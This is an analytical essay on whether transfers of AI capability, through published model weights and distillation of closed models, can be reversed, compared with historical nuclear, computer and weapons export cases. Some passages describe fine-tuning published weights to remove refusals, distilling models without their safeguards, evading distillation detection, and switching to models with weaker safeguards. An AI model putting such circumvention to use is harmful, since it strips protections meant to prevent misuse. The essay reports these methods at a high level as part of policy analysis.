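Other countries can gain some of an AI model's capabilities without any hardware crossing a border. A developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run, or it may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access to this "closed" model through accounts. A competitor with an account can train its own model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. The developer can close the account at once, but it can't recall published weights or answers the model has already given.

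### Why deleting the original changes nothing

In July 2023 the American company Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models. The version with 13 billion weights takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and can be downloaded in about 35 minutes at 100 megabits per second. A downloaded copy is identical to the original and runs without contacting Meta. If Meta deleted the file from its website, existing copies would still work, and their owners could still pass them on.

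In early 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta tried to recall the weights by asking websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

Meta's terms for Llama 2 forbade military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had trained the model further on about 100,000 military dialogues. Meta called the use unauthorised and the model outdated, but it could not disable the researchers' copy or cut off their access by closing an account.

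ChatBIT's military value is uncertain. The researchers did not explain how they measured its performance or say whether the army used it. Chinese companies were publishing capable models of their own by 2024, so the researchers could probably have built something similar without Llama.

A developer also cannot repair a model after publishing its weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. If the developer then releases a safer version, users can keep the old one.

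### American policy on model weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It assessed marginal risk, the danger that a published model adds to that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This was a reasonable approach to future releases, but if monitoring revealed a danger in a model that was already public, the government could restrict only later models.

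The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included the first export controls on model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). The controls applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published ones. A licence requirement would have done very little to stop the spread of published weights, because anyone can download them.

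Training effort is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. A common estimate is

training operations = 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. The rule would not have covered such a model even if an American company had built it and kept the weights secret.

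The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips formally repealed it. The new rule's text, quoted by The Vanguard USA, states that the old one "has never been enforced", so the old rule provides no evidence about whether a licence requirement for closed weights would work.

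### How distillation works

Distillation passes on part of a model's capability without copying its weights. In a 2015 paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to the possible answers. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because the service doesn't reveal these probabilities, so they train on the text it returns instead, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a developer of the American model Olmo 3.

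The student model's developer sends the teacher model many questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards the poor ones and trains the student to predict the rest, one token at a time. For each token, the training program calculates a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 10 percent gives a penalty of 2.3, and 50 percent gives 0.7. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the penalty, so the student gradually answers more like the teacher.

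AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). In a letter dated 12 February 2026 to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting a model's reasoning and now combined it with generated data, large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers.

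Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger numbers and added new names.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
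|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The later figures overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of these exchanges, but may have used others only to answer customers. Zhipu used many of its exchanges with Claude to clean data it had already collected.

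Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

Three American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. But some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both DeepSeek models appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the campaign dates would still be wrong.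 The advisory also lists a model whose weights OpenAI had published, which Moonshot could have used without an account.

### What the accused companies and Beijing say

The companies have said little. In February 2026 Liu noted that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

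China's commerce ministry answered instead. It called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also said that American developers had distilled Chinese models, and there is some support for this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts to use it. The ministry's argument is a good defence of distillation, but not of the alleged fraud.

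### How much capability distillation conveys

Small experiments show that a student model can learn a lot from a few examples. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* found that fewer than 920 examples notably improved a model's reasoning. The distilled model outperformed versions trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program reinforces what works.

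The gain depends heavily on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model with 3 billion weights on answers from three leading American models and tested it on two sets of math problems.

| Training | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
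| Worked solutions from a leading model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The teachers' worked solutions greatly improved the student model's results on the school problems. On the harder problems, they raised its score by at most five percentage points over training on questions and answers alone. Part of the gain on the school problems may come from learning to set out a solution, since a base model that gets less than 1 percent of school arithmetic right may be capable of more than its answers show. The student model was very small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a large Chinese model gains.

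For large models, the best evidence is the judgement of people who build them. The newsletter Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Olmo 3's developers had used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from sample answers, so Moonshot's and MiniMax's totals were enough to improve a model meaningfully. But Interconnects doubted that distillation was "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese models could do after this later training.

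That judgement rested partly on small numbers, and the larger allegations made since then weaken it. On the same assumption about length, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. However, more data of the same kind usually brings diminishing returns, and Interconnects warns that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse.

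Its other argument still holds. The best models learn a great deal from reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computing power because the student model has to produce its own attempts. A developer at the American company Zyphra argues similarly in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled answers mostly give the student a starting point, and that the larger gains come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. He adds that Chinese companies could hire experts to write similar data, but that distillation is much cheaper and easier. If he is right, ending distillation would raise their costs and delay them somewhat, but would not remove the capability.

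Another approach is to look for traces of the teacher in finished models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* tested whether models gave contradictory accounts of their identity and how closely their answers resembled those of other models. It found a high degree of distillation in most well-known models, but not in Claude, Google's Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao. The Doubao result is evidence that a major Chinese developer can build a model without heavy distillation. However, the method can't distinguish deliberate copying from chatbot text that a model picked up from the web, and it doesn't measure how much ability a model gained from the text it learned from other models.

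The White House wrote in April 2026 that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. One strong model is enough to refute a general claim that Chinese models are inferior, but it doesn't show that the model's skills came from distillation.

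Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a student achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If this is correct, a company can't prevent the transfer just by blocking dangerous questions. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* found that researchers linked to the Chinese army and defence industry had published work on distillation, including ways to avoid detection.

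### Closing the accounts

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its models from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many developers there used the models anyway. After the block, programs that relied on a direct connection to OpenAI stopped working until their owners switched to another model or found another way to connect. Chinese AI companies quickly offered to take over these customers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, said its service to Chinese customers had not changed.

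Developers who lost access kept the answers and code they had saved, and any model they had trained on that output. They also kept what they had learned about building products with a language model.

In September 2025, Anthropic closed a different route to its models. It already refused to serve customers in China, but a Chinese company could open an account through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Like the chip rules of 2026, the new rule was based on who owns the customer. It excluded any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another unsupported country, wherever that company operated.

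An ownership rule can end the accounts of subsidiaries that identify themselves honestly, but it does much less against customers who lie. Anthropic described one reseller that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and replaced each one that was banned. According to Anthropic, Alibaba quickly shifted to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 it had been using. Some companies didn't need accounts. SenseTime, for example, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

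Closing accounts quickly matters because nobody can take back the answers already given. Alibaba's campaign reportedly peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a week's delay would let through about 21 million exchanges, more than the total Anthropic reported in February.

Companies can also limit what an account reveals. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, though honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding, which makes the saved text less useful for training. It also reports that Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Fable, its strongest publicly available model, but gave up after the safeguards interfered. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it thought had weaker safeguards.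 A company therefore gains less from protecting one model if its older models or its competitors' models can still be distilled.

Withholding a model from the public may be the most effective restriction. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. But this approach is expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access. Interconnects expects leading developers to keep offering their models to outside programmers for the near future, and distillation to continue as long as they do. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests that governments should control who may use advanced models, how much and for which queries, alongside limits on computing power. Allied countries would need to apply the same rules, or customers would get access through the country with the weakest ones.

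### Does a released model stop mattering?

A published model stays the same while newer ones improve. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Both estimates are for the best open models at the time. Any one model falls much further behind as it ages. For example, hardly anyone would choose Llama 2 for demanding work in 2026.

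A four-month lead is far shorter than the seven or eight years by which Soviet copies trailed IBM's mainframes. The real lead may be longer than four months. Interconnects notes that Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models, approach standard tests in a way that makes their models look closer to the American ones than they are.

A company that distills another company's model could still get ahead of it by adding its own training to what it copies. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's medium-sized model was once ahead of its largest one, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from early versions of the larger model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that because Chinese companies distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us", AP reported. That argument fits a company that only copies, since it has to wait for each new model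 to be released.

When a capability is dangerous in itself, it matters much less that a published model falls behind the best closed ones. Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first able to guide an unskilled person through a certain kind of cyberattack. With a lag of four to seven months, a published model could do the same between May and August. A year later the best closed models may be far better, but the published one can still guide the attack. Someone with a copy may even make it more capable by training it further or giving it better tools.

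Cyberattacks are an imperfect example of a threshold capability, because defenders can respond. If a software company repairs the flaw an attack depends on, the old model's advice stops working against everyone who installs the repair. Defenders can therefore benefit from the months before open models catch up if they use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws. But hospitals and small firms that run old software may not install the repairs for years, and a 2026 model could remain dangerous to them long after it has dropped out of the rankings.

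## When a transfer can be reversed: the cases compared

Governments have recovered little of the technology they regretted transferring. The last column of the table covers the advantage they hoped to protect, which was a lead in some cases and the absence of another nuclear power in others.

| What crossed, and to whom | Attempt to undo it | What came back or stopped | The advantage afterwards |
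|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb know-how, to Britain | End of American cooperation, 1946 | Teaching stopped | Lost when Britain tested a bomb in 1952 |
| Bomb know-how and plants, to China | Withdrawal of Soviet experts, 1960 | Some blueprints came back; teaching stopped | Lost in 1964, after a delay of up to about three years |
| CIRUS reactor and heavy water, to India | Canadian cut-off, 1974 | Nothing came back; the reactor ran until 2010 | Lost; India kept the plutonium |
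| Highly enriched reactor fuel, to dozens of countries | Negotiated returns | Thousands of kilograms left the host countries | Less material to steal or misuse |
| Centrifuges, to Libya | Removal by agreement, 2004 | Nearly all the equipment left | Kept; Libya never had a bomb |
| Centrifuge designs, to Iran | Limits of 2015; bombing in 2025 | Use fell while the limits held | Uncertain; inspectors cannot find the uranium |
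| Computers, to the Soviet Union | Stricter licensing from 1980 | Later sales stopped | Kept; Soviet machines stayed years behind |
| Machine tools, to the Soviet Union | Penalties on some of the sellers | Nothing came back | Reduced; Soviet submarines became quieter |
| Rocket advice, to China | Satellite controls restored in 1999 | Nothing came back | Chinese rockets stayed reliable; American satellite makers lost market share |
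| Chipmaking tools, to three Chinese firms | Withdrawal of American staff from 2018 | One firm stalled; two carried on | Partly kept |
| AI chips, to China | Bans on sales from 2022 | Some later sales stopped; old chips stayed in use | Old chips lose relative value |
| Rented AI chips, to Chinese firms | Licence rule of November 2026 | No known contract had ended by early December | Too early to judge |
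| AI model weights and answers | Removal requests and closed accounts | Some access stopped; copies remain | A lead of months, which newer models maintain |

Most of the differences depend on six conditions: whether anyone can find and count the item, whether the recipient can copy or improve it, whether it needs continuing supply, who else could provide that supply, whether the recipient consents, and whether the capability is a threshold or lies on a moving frontier. Thirteen cases are too few to separate these conditions statistically, and some occur together. For example, a government that consents to a return will usually show inspectors where to look. Cases that break a pattern therefore deserve particular attention.

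### Getting the item back

An item must be found before it can be returned, but knowing where it is does not guarantee its return. Inspectors at Vinča could check the fuel against the records, and all of it left. Everyone knew where the CIRUS reactor was, yet Canada got nothing back. In Iran, inspectors had measured the highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but a good inventory helps only while someone can check it, and they lost track of the uranium when their visits stopped.

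The recipient consented to every large physical return, though Yugoslavia did so under pressure. The Soviet experts who left China with blueprints are a partial exception, as they could take them because they still held them. Bombing needs no consent, but in Iran it destroyed plants without recovering any uranium.

A return also achieves little if the recipient, or anyone who might supply the recipient, has kept a copy. Libya's centrifuges went to Tennessee, but the supply network's designs survived on computers elsewhere. But having a copy of a document does not always provide the capability it describes. Soviet engineers had the documentation to duplicate a Japanese memory plant but could not get the original plant to produce anything close to its rated output. Copying model weights does provide the capability, because a downloaded copy works at once.

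### Stopping its use

A supplier can stop the use of an exported item if the item needs something that only that supplier provides. Fujian Jinhua's production stalled when its American engineers and Taiwanese partner left, but the CIRUS reactor and DeepSeek's chips kept running for years without their suppliers' help. Rented computing is the most dependent on its supplier, because it works only while the operator keeps the account open.

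The Soviet Union withdrew its installers and parts before China's Lanzhou enrichment plant was finished. China had no other supplier but still completed the plant, although this took more than three years. A recipient's need for continuing supply therefore gives the supplier lasting control only if the recipient cannot learn to replace what the supplier provides.

Other suppliers often make this learning unnecessary. The Soviet Union ordered an Italian engine line for its Kama trucks, and SMIC kept its Dutch and Japanese suppliers. But Jinhua had nobody left who could complete its process. How much a second supplier helps therefore depends on what the recipient can already do.

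Governments can try to limit a buyer's alternative suppliers by agreement. According to NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation*, India's 1974 nuclear test led to American efforts to establish the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Exporting states coordinate their rules through the group, which could make it harder for later buyers to play suppliers off against each other, but India already had its reactor.

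### Regaining the lead

When a technology keeps improving, the leader can pull ahead again without recovering anything it exported, as the earlier examples of recovery times and ageing chips showed. The Soviet computer industry is the best historical case. Its engineers copied capably, but IBM kept moving ahead. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, keeps its value even when the leader builds better ones.

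Satellites are an exception because American firms still seem to have lost customers as a result of the restored controls, even though the industry was advancing. The recovery-time formula includes the speeds of both the leader and the follower, and a control that takes revenue from the leader's firms can slow the leader as well as the follower.

The same technology can also fall on both sides of the distinction. For example, a published AI model may drop in the rankings but still be able to guide a cyberattack.

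### Does nuclear aid lead to nuclear weapons?

The results of a comparison depend on which cases are chosen. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem, at least for nuclear technology, by studying every country for which they have data.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year, 5,901 in total. Kroenig defined "sensitive nuclear assistance" as helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. He required at least two sources for each case and found 12 recipients.

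Kroenig estimated how this help changed a country's hazard, which is its chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year if it does not yet have them. In the type of model he used, a factor with the coefficient b multiplies the hazard by e^b. After he allowed for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government, the coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093:

e^2.093 = 8.1

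A recipient's hazard was 711 percent higher than that of a similar country without help, or about eight times as high. Among the 18 states with weapons programmes, it was 338 percent higher.

Recipients might differ from other countries in ways that also make them more likely to build a bomb, such as having more industry or long-standing rivals. Kroenig therefore matched the recipients' observations with those of the most similar countries that had received no help. The estimated hazard was then almost 13 times as high. But matching can correct only for measured differences, and it is hard to measure how badly a government wants the bomb. A determined government will probably both look for foreign help and work harder at home.

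The result also rests on very few successes. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The other nine recipients of such assistance had no nuclear weapons by 2000. Kroenig reports that his finding holds if he drops any one of the three successes but loses statistical significance if he drops any two.

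Domestic industry had a larger estimated effect than foreign help. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had a hazard about 31 times that of other countries. This supports the pattern in the cases, where the recipient's own abilities largely determined what a cut-off achieved.

Kroenig did not test what happens when help ends. His measure records whether a state has *ever* received assistance, so China counts as a recipient from 1958 onwards and the Soviet withdrawal of 1960 changes nothing in the data. It also gives Egypt, whose nuclear programme he calls rudimentary, the same value as Israel, for which France built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant. India is not on his list. He excluded help with reactors, even though India made the plutonium for its first explosion in one.

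Fuhrmann (2009) studied this broader kind of help in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. He found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made states more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they faced a security threat. He argues that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

Kroenig's own check on reactors gave the opposite result. Countries that had received help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working, since members give up nuclear weapons in return for access to help with civilian nuclear energy. He later co-wrote a critical reply to Fuhrmann, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig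 and colleagues, 2010).

The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann started from agreements, which can cover training as well as hardware, while in his check Kroenig recorded only whether a country had ever had help with a reactor. Suppliers also choose their customers, and if they prefer governments that accept inspections, reactor exports will look safe even if the reactors themselves are not.

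*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) disputes the long-standing view that civilian and military nuclear technology are nearly the same. *Supply to Deny* argues that research on the risks of nuclear assistance has overshadowed its role in preventing proliferation. The return of research reactor fuel fits this argument, because suppliers could offer the hosts a less dangerous fuel in exchange, which gave them more to bargain with than if they had never exported anything.

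### When help slows a programme down

Some states that received sensitive nuclear help made little progress, and a few may have done worse because of it. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, counts at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and thinks their success was limited. He distinguishes gaining access to a technology from putting it into production and fitting it into an existing programme. A state can fail at either of these later stages if its staff lack tacit knowledge, its industry cannot make the parts, or its officials manage the programme badly.

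Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuges are Montgomery's main example. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. His plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen certain materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine that spins below the speed at which its rotor starts to bend and vibrate. It switched to Khan's design and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the centrifuge took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed the simpler kind on their own.

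Libya and Iran inherited the same difficult design. Khan said they lacked the infrastructure and trained staff. His customers also used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies recognise their orders. Agents tracked Libya's components from the factory to the ship they intercepted in 2003. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed proliferation overall. North Korea did better than Libya or Iran because it chose a superior Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first bomb, tested in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward much.

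Montgomery claimed more broadly in Koch's *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago magazine article, that many states that "tried and failed" to build nuclear weapons, such as Libya and Iraq, "had a lot of assistance". His Wilson Center profile, *Alexander H. Montgomery*, which summarises his research, adds that every later programme took longer than the Manhattan Project.

These observations do not show that help caused the delays. Few governments could spend as much on a bomb as the United States did during the war. Montgomery also accepts that states that ask for help are often the least able to use it, so Libya might have failed just as badly without Khan. Pakistan is better evidence, because it gave up a simpler plan to follow him. Even there, comparing six years with two means comparing a difficult machine with easier ones.

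Kroenig's average and Montgomery's examples are compatible if help speeds up competent programmes and distracts weak ones. In that case, withdrawing help may make little difference to a weak programme, which would not have succeeded soon anyway. It can delay a competent programme, but only if the supplier acts before the recipient's engineers can continue alone.

### Why stolen designs may not be enough

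Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, make a similar argument about conventional weapons. Many scholars of international relations assume that a latecomer can save time and money by copying the leader. Gilli and Gilli accept that this was true before the First World War, but argue that weapons have since become so complex that they are much harder to copy.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each part may interfere with others, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of parts:

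pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

A set of 300 parts has 44,850 possible pairs, and a set of 300,000 has about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs that do. They learn this largely by experience, and much of what they learn stays in the organisation that built the aircraft. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quoted former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

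They tested the argument on two cases. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's *Dreadnought* battleship between 1890 and 1916, despite significant obstacles. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter between 1991 and 2018, even though it could buy components on a global market and steal digital files. The choice of cases is clever because the circumstances in each favoured the opposite result. But the cases were a century apart, and the two countries differed in much more than the complexity of what they tried to copy.

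The political scientist Robert Farley, writing in The Diplomat (*From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, 2019), agreed that the argument works well for very advanced systems that draw on a wide industrial base. He was less sure that it applies to cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialised countries can make and which greatly worry governments. He also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth, a point that Gilli and Gilli took up in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Farley's objection matters for export controls because a copy can be worse than the original and still be good enough to threaten a neighbour.

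If Gilli and Gilli are right, a government that loses the drawings of a fighter may not need them back, since the thief lacks the organisation to use them. This is much less reassuring for AI models. Training a leading model takes a great deal of experience, but running a copy takes very little, so a thief that could not train the next model could still use the one it stole.

### The value of waiting before a sale

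When a transfer cannot be undone, delaying it has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit estimate leaves out. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about development that destroys a natural environment, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. A government that waits can use anything it learns in the meantime to decide whether to go ahead, which it can't do once the transfer is made.

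In an invented example, exporting a technology earns 4 in each of two periods, but there is a 30 percent chance that it proves harmful, at a cost of 20. If the government waits, it learns during the first period whether the technology is harmful and exports it in the second only if it is not.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now, with no possibility of recall | 4 + 4 − 0.3 × 20 | 2 |
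| Wait, then sell only if harmless | 0.7 × 4 | 2.8 |
| Sell now, with a full recall before any harm | 4 + 0.7 × 4 | 6.8 |

An official who compared selling now with never selling would sell, because selling now is worth 2 and never selling is worth nothing. Waiting is better than both, even though it gives up a period's income. All of its value comes from learning. A government that learned nothing would face the same 30 percent risk in the second period, when a sale would be worth 4 − 6 = −2, so it would never sell. Waiting is worth 2.8 if it settles the question, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of settling it is at least 71 percent (2 ÷ 2.8).

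Waiting may also lose the market, for example because the customer turns to a competitor. If this happens with probability q, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 2.8. Selling now is better when

q > 1 − 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.29

The estimate of harm matters just as much. If the probability of harm is 20 percent instead of 30, selling now yields 4 and waiting yields 3.2. The two are equal at 25 percent. Small errors in an intelligence estimate can reverse the decision, and such errors are common. Montgomery examined American assessments of 16 countries suspected of pursuing nuclear weapons, and Koch reports that he found overestimates of nuclear capabilities in nine.

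The best result in the table comes from being able to recall the technology, and even an unreliable recall can make selling now better than waiting. If the recall succeeds with probability r and a failed attempt adds no further loss, selling now is worth 2 + 4.8r, which exceeds the value of waiting once r is above one in six. A recall feature can be worth including even if it makes the product less attractive. In the earlier example of a chip that Washington could switch off, buyers would pay almost a quarter less. If income fell from 4 to 3 a period and the recall always worked, the sale would yield 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, still far more than waiting. However, the recall would have to come before the harm.

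### Two irreversible losses in the chip debate

Opponents and supporters of selling AI chips to China both argue that the other side's policy would do permanent damage. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, warns that Chinese companies would stockpile American parts, reverse-engineer them where possible and extract know-how from the suppliers. The United States could not take these gains back by restoring its controls later, which is the argument for waiting before allowing sales.

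Elly Rostoum, writing for the Washington policy institute CEPA when Nvidia's H20 went back on sale, argued that the controls had accelerated Chinese chip innovation, hurt American exporters, and offered a temporary head start at best. If refusing to sell helps a Chinese industry grow, allowing sales later will not make that industry disappear. This is the risk of losing the market, and supporters of sales in effect believe that q is well above 0.29.

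They can make their case stronger by adding that a Chinese chip could do the same harm as an American one. Suppose that whenever waiting loses the market, the customer gets an equivalent product elsewhere, with the same 30 percent chance of a cost of 20. Waiting is then worth

(1 − q) × 2.8 − q × 6 = 2.8 − 8.8q

and selling now is better as soon as q exceeds 9 percent. This version assumes that the substitute is as capable as the American chip and arrives just as soon. The high prices of H200 servers in China suggest that in 2026 it was neither.

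FDD replies that Beijing would treat access to American chips as temporary whatever Washington did, because the Chinese government had decided on self-reliance before the controls began. If China will close its market after one period anyway, the United States has no long-term market to protect by selling early. Selling now would earn 4 only once and still carry the risk, so it would be worth 4 − 6 = −2.

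The disagreement is therefore largely about whether American decisions change what China builds. Montgomery raises the same question about export controls in general. He notes that exports can discourage a customer from developing its own technology, make it dependent on the supplier, and let the supplier monitor or sabotage the customer's activities. A customer may also infer from a refusal that the technology is worth having.

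The two-period example leaves out some features of the chip trade. Chips age, so part of the harm from a sale fades without a recall. Chatham House argues that better algorithms increasingly let developers do more with the same hardware, which would make old chips useful for longer. It also criticises Washington for changing its policy so often that allied suppliers cannot plan. A government that waits to learn must be willing to change its policy, so it will probably cause some of this uncertainty even when it learns the right lesson.

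Governments could also sell a limited number of chips to buyers who accept inspections, which might show how the buyers use them and whether orders for Chinese chips fall. The American licences for the H200 could have served as such an experiment, but Beijing has blocked most of the imports, and chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse provide little information about use or demand.
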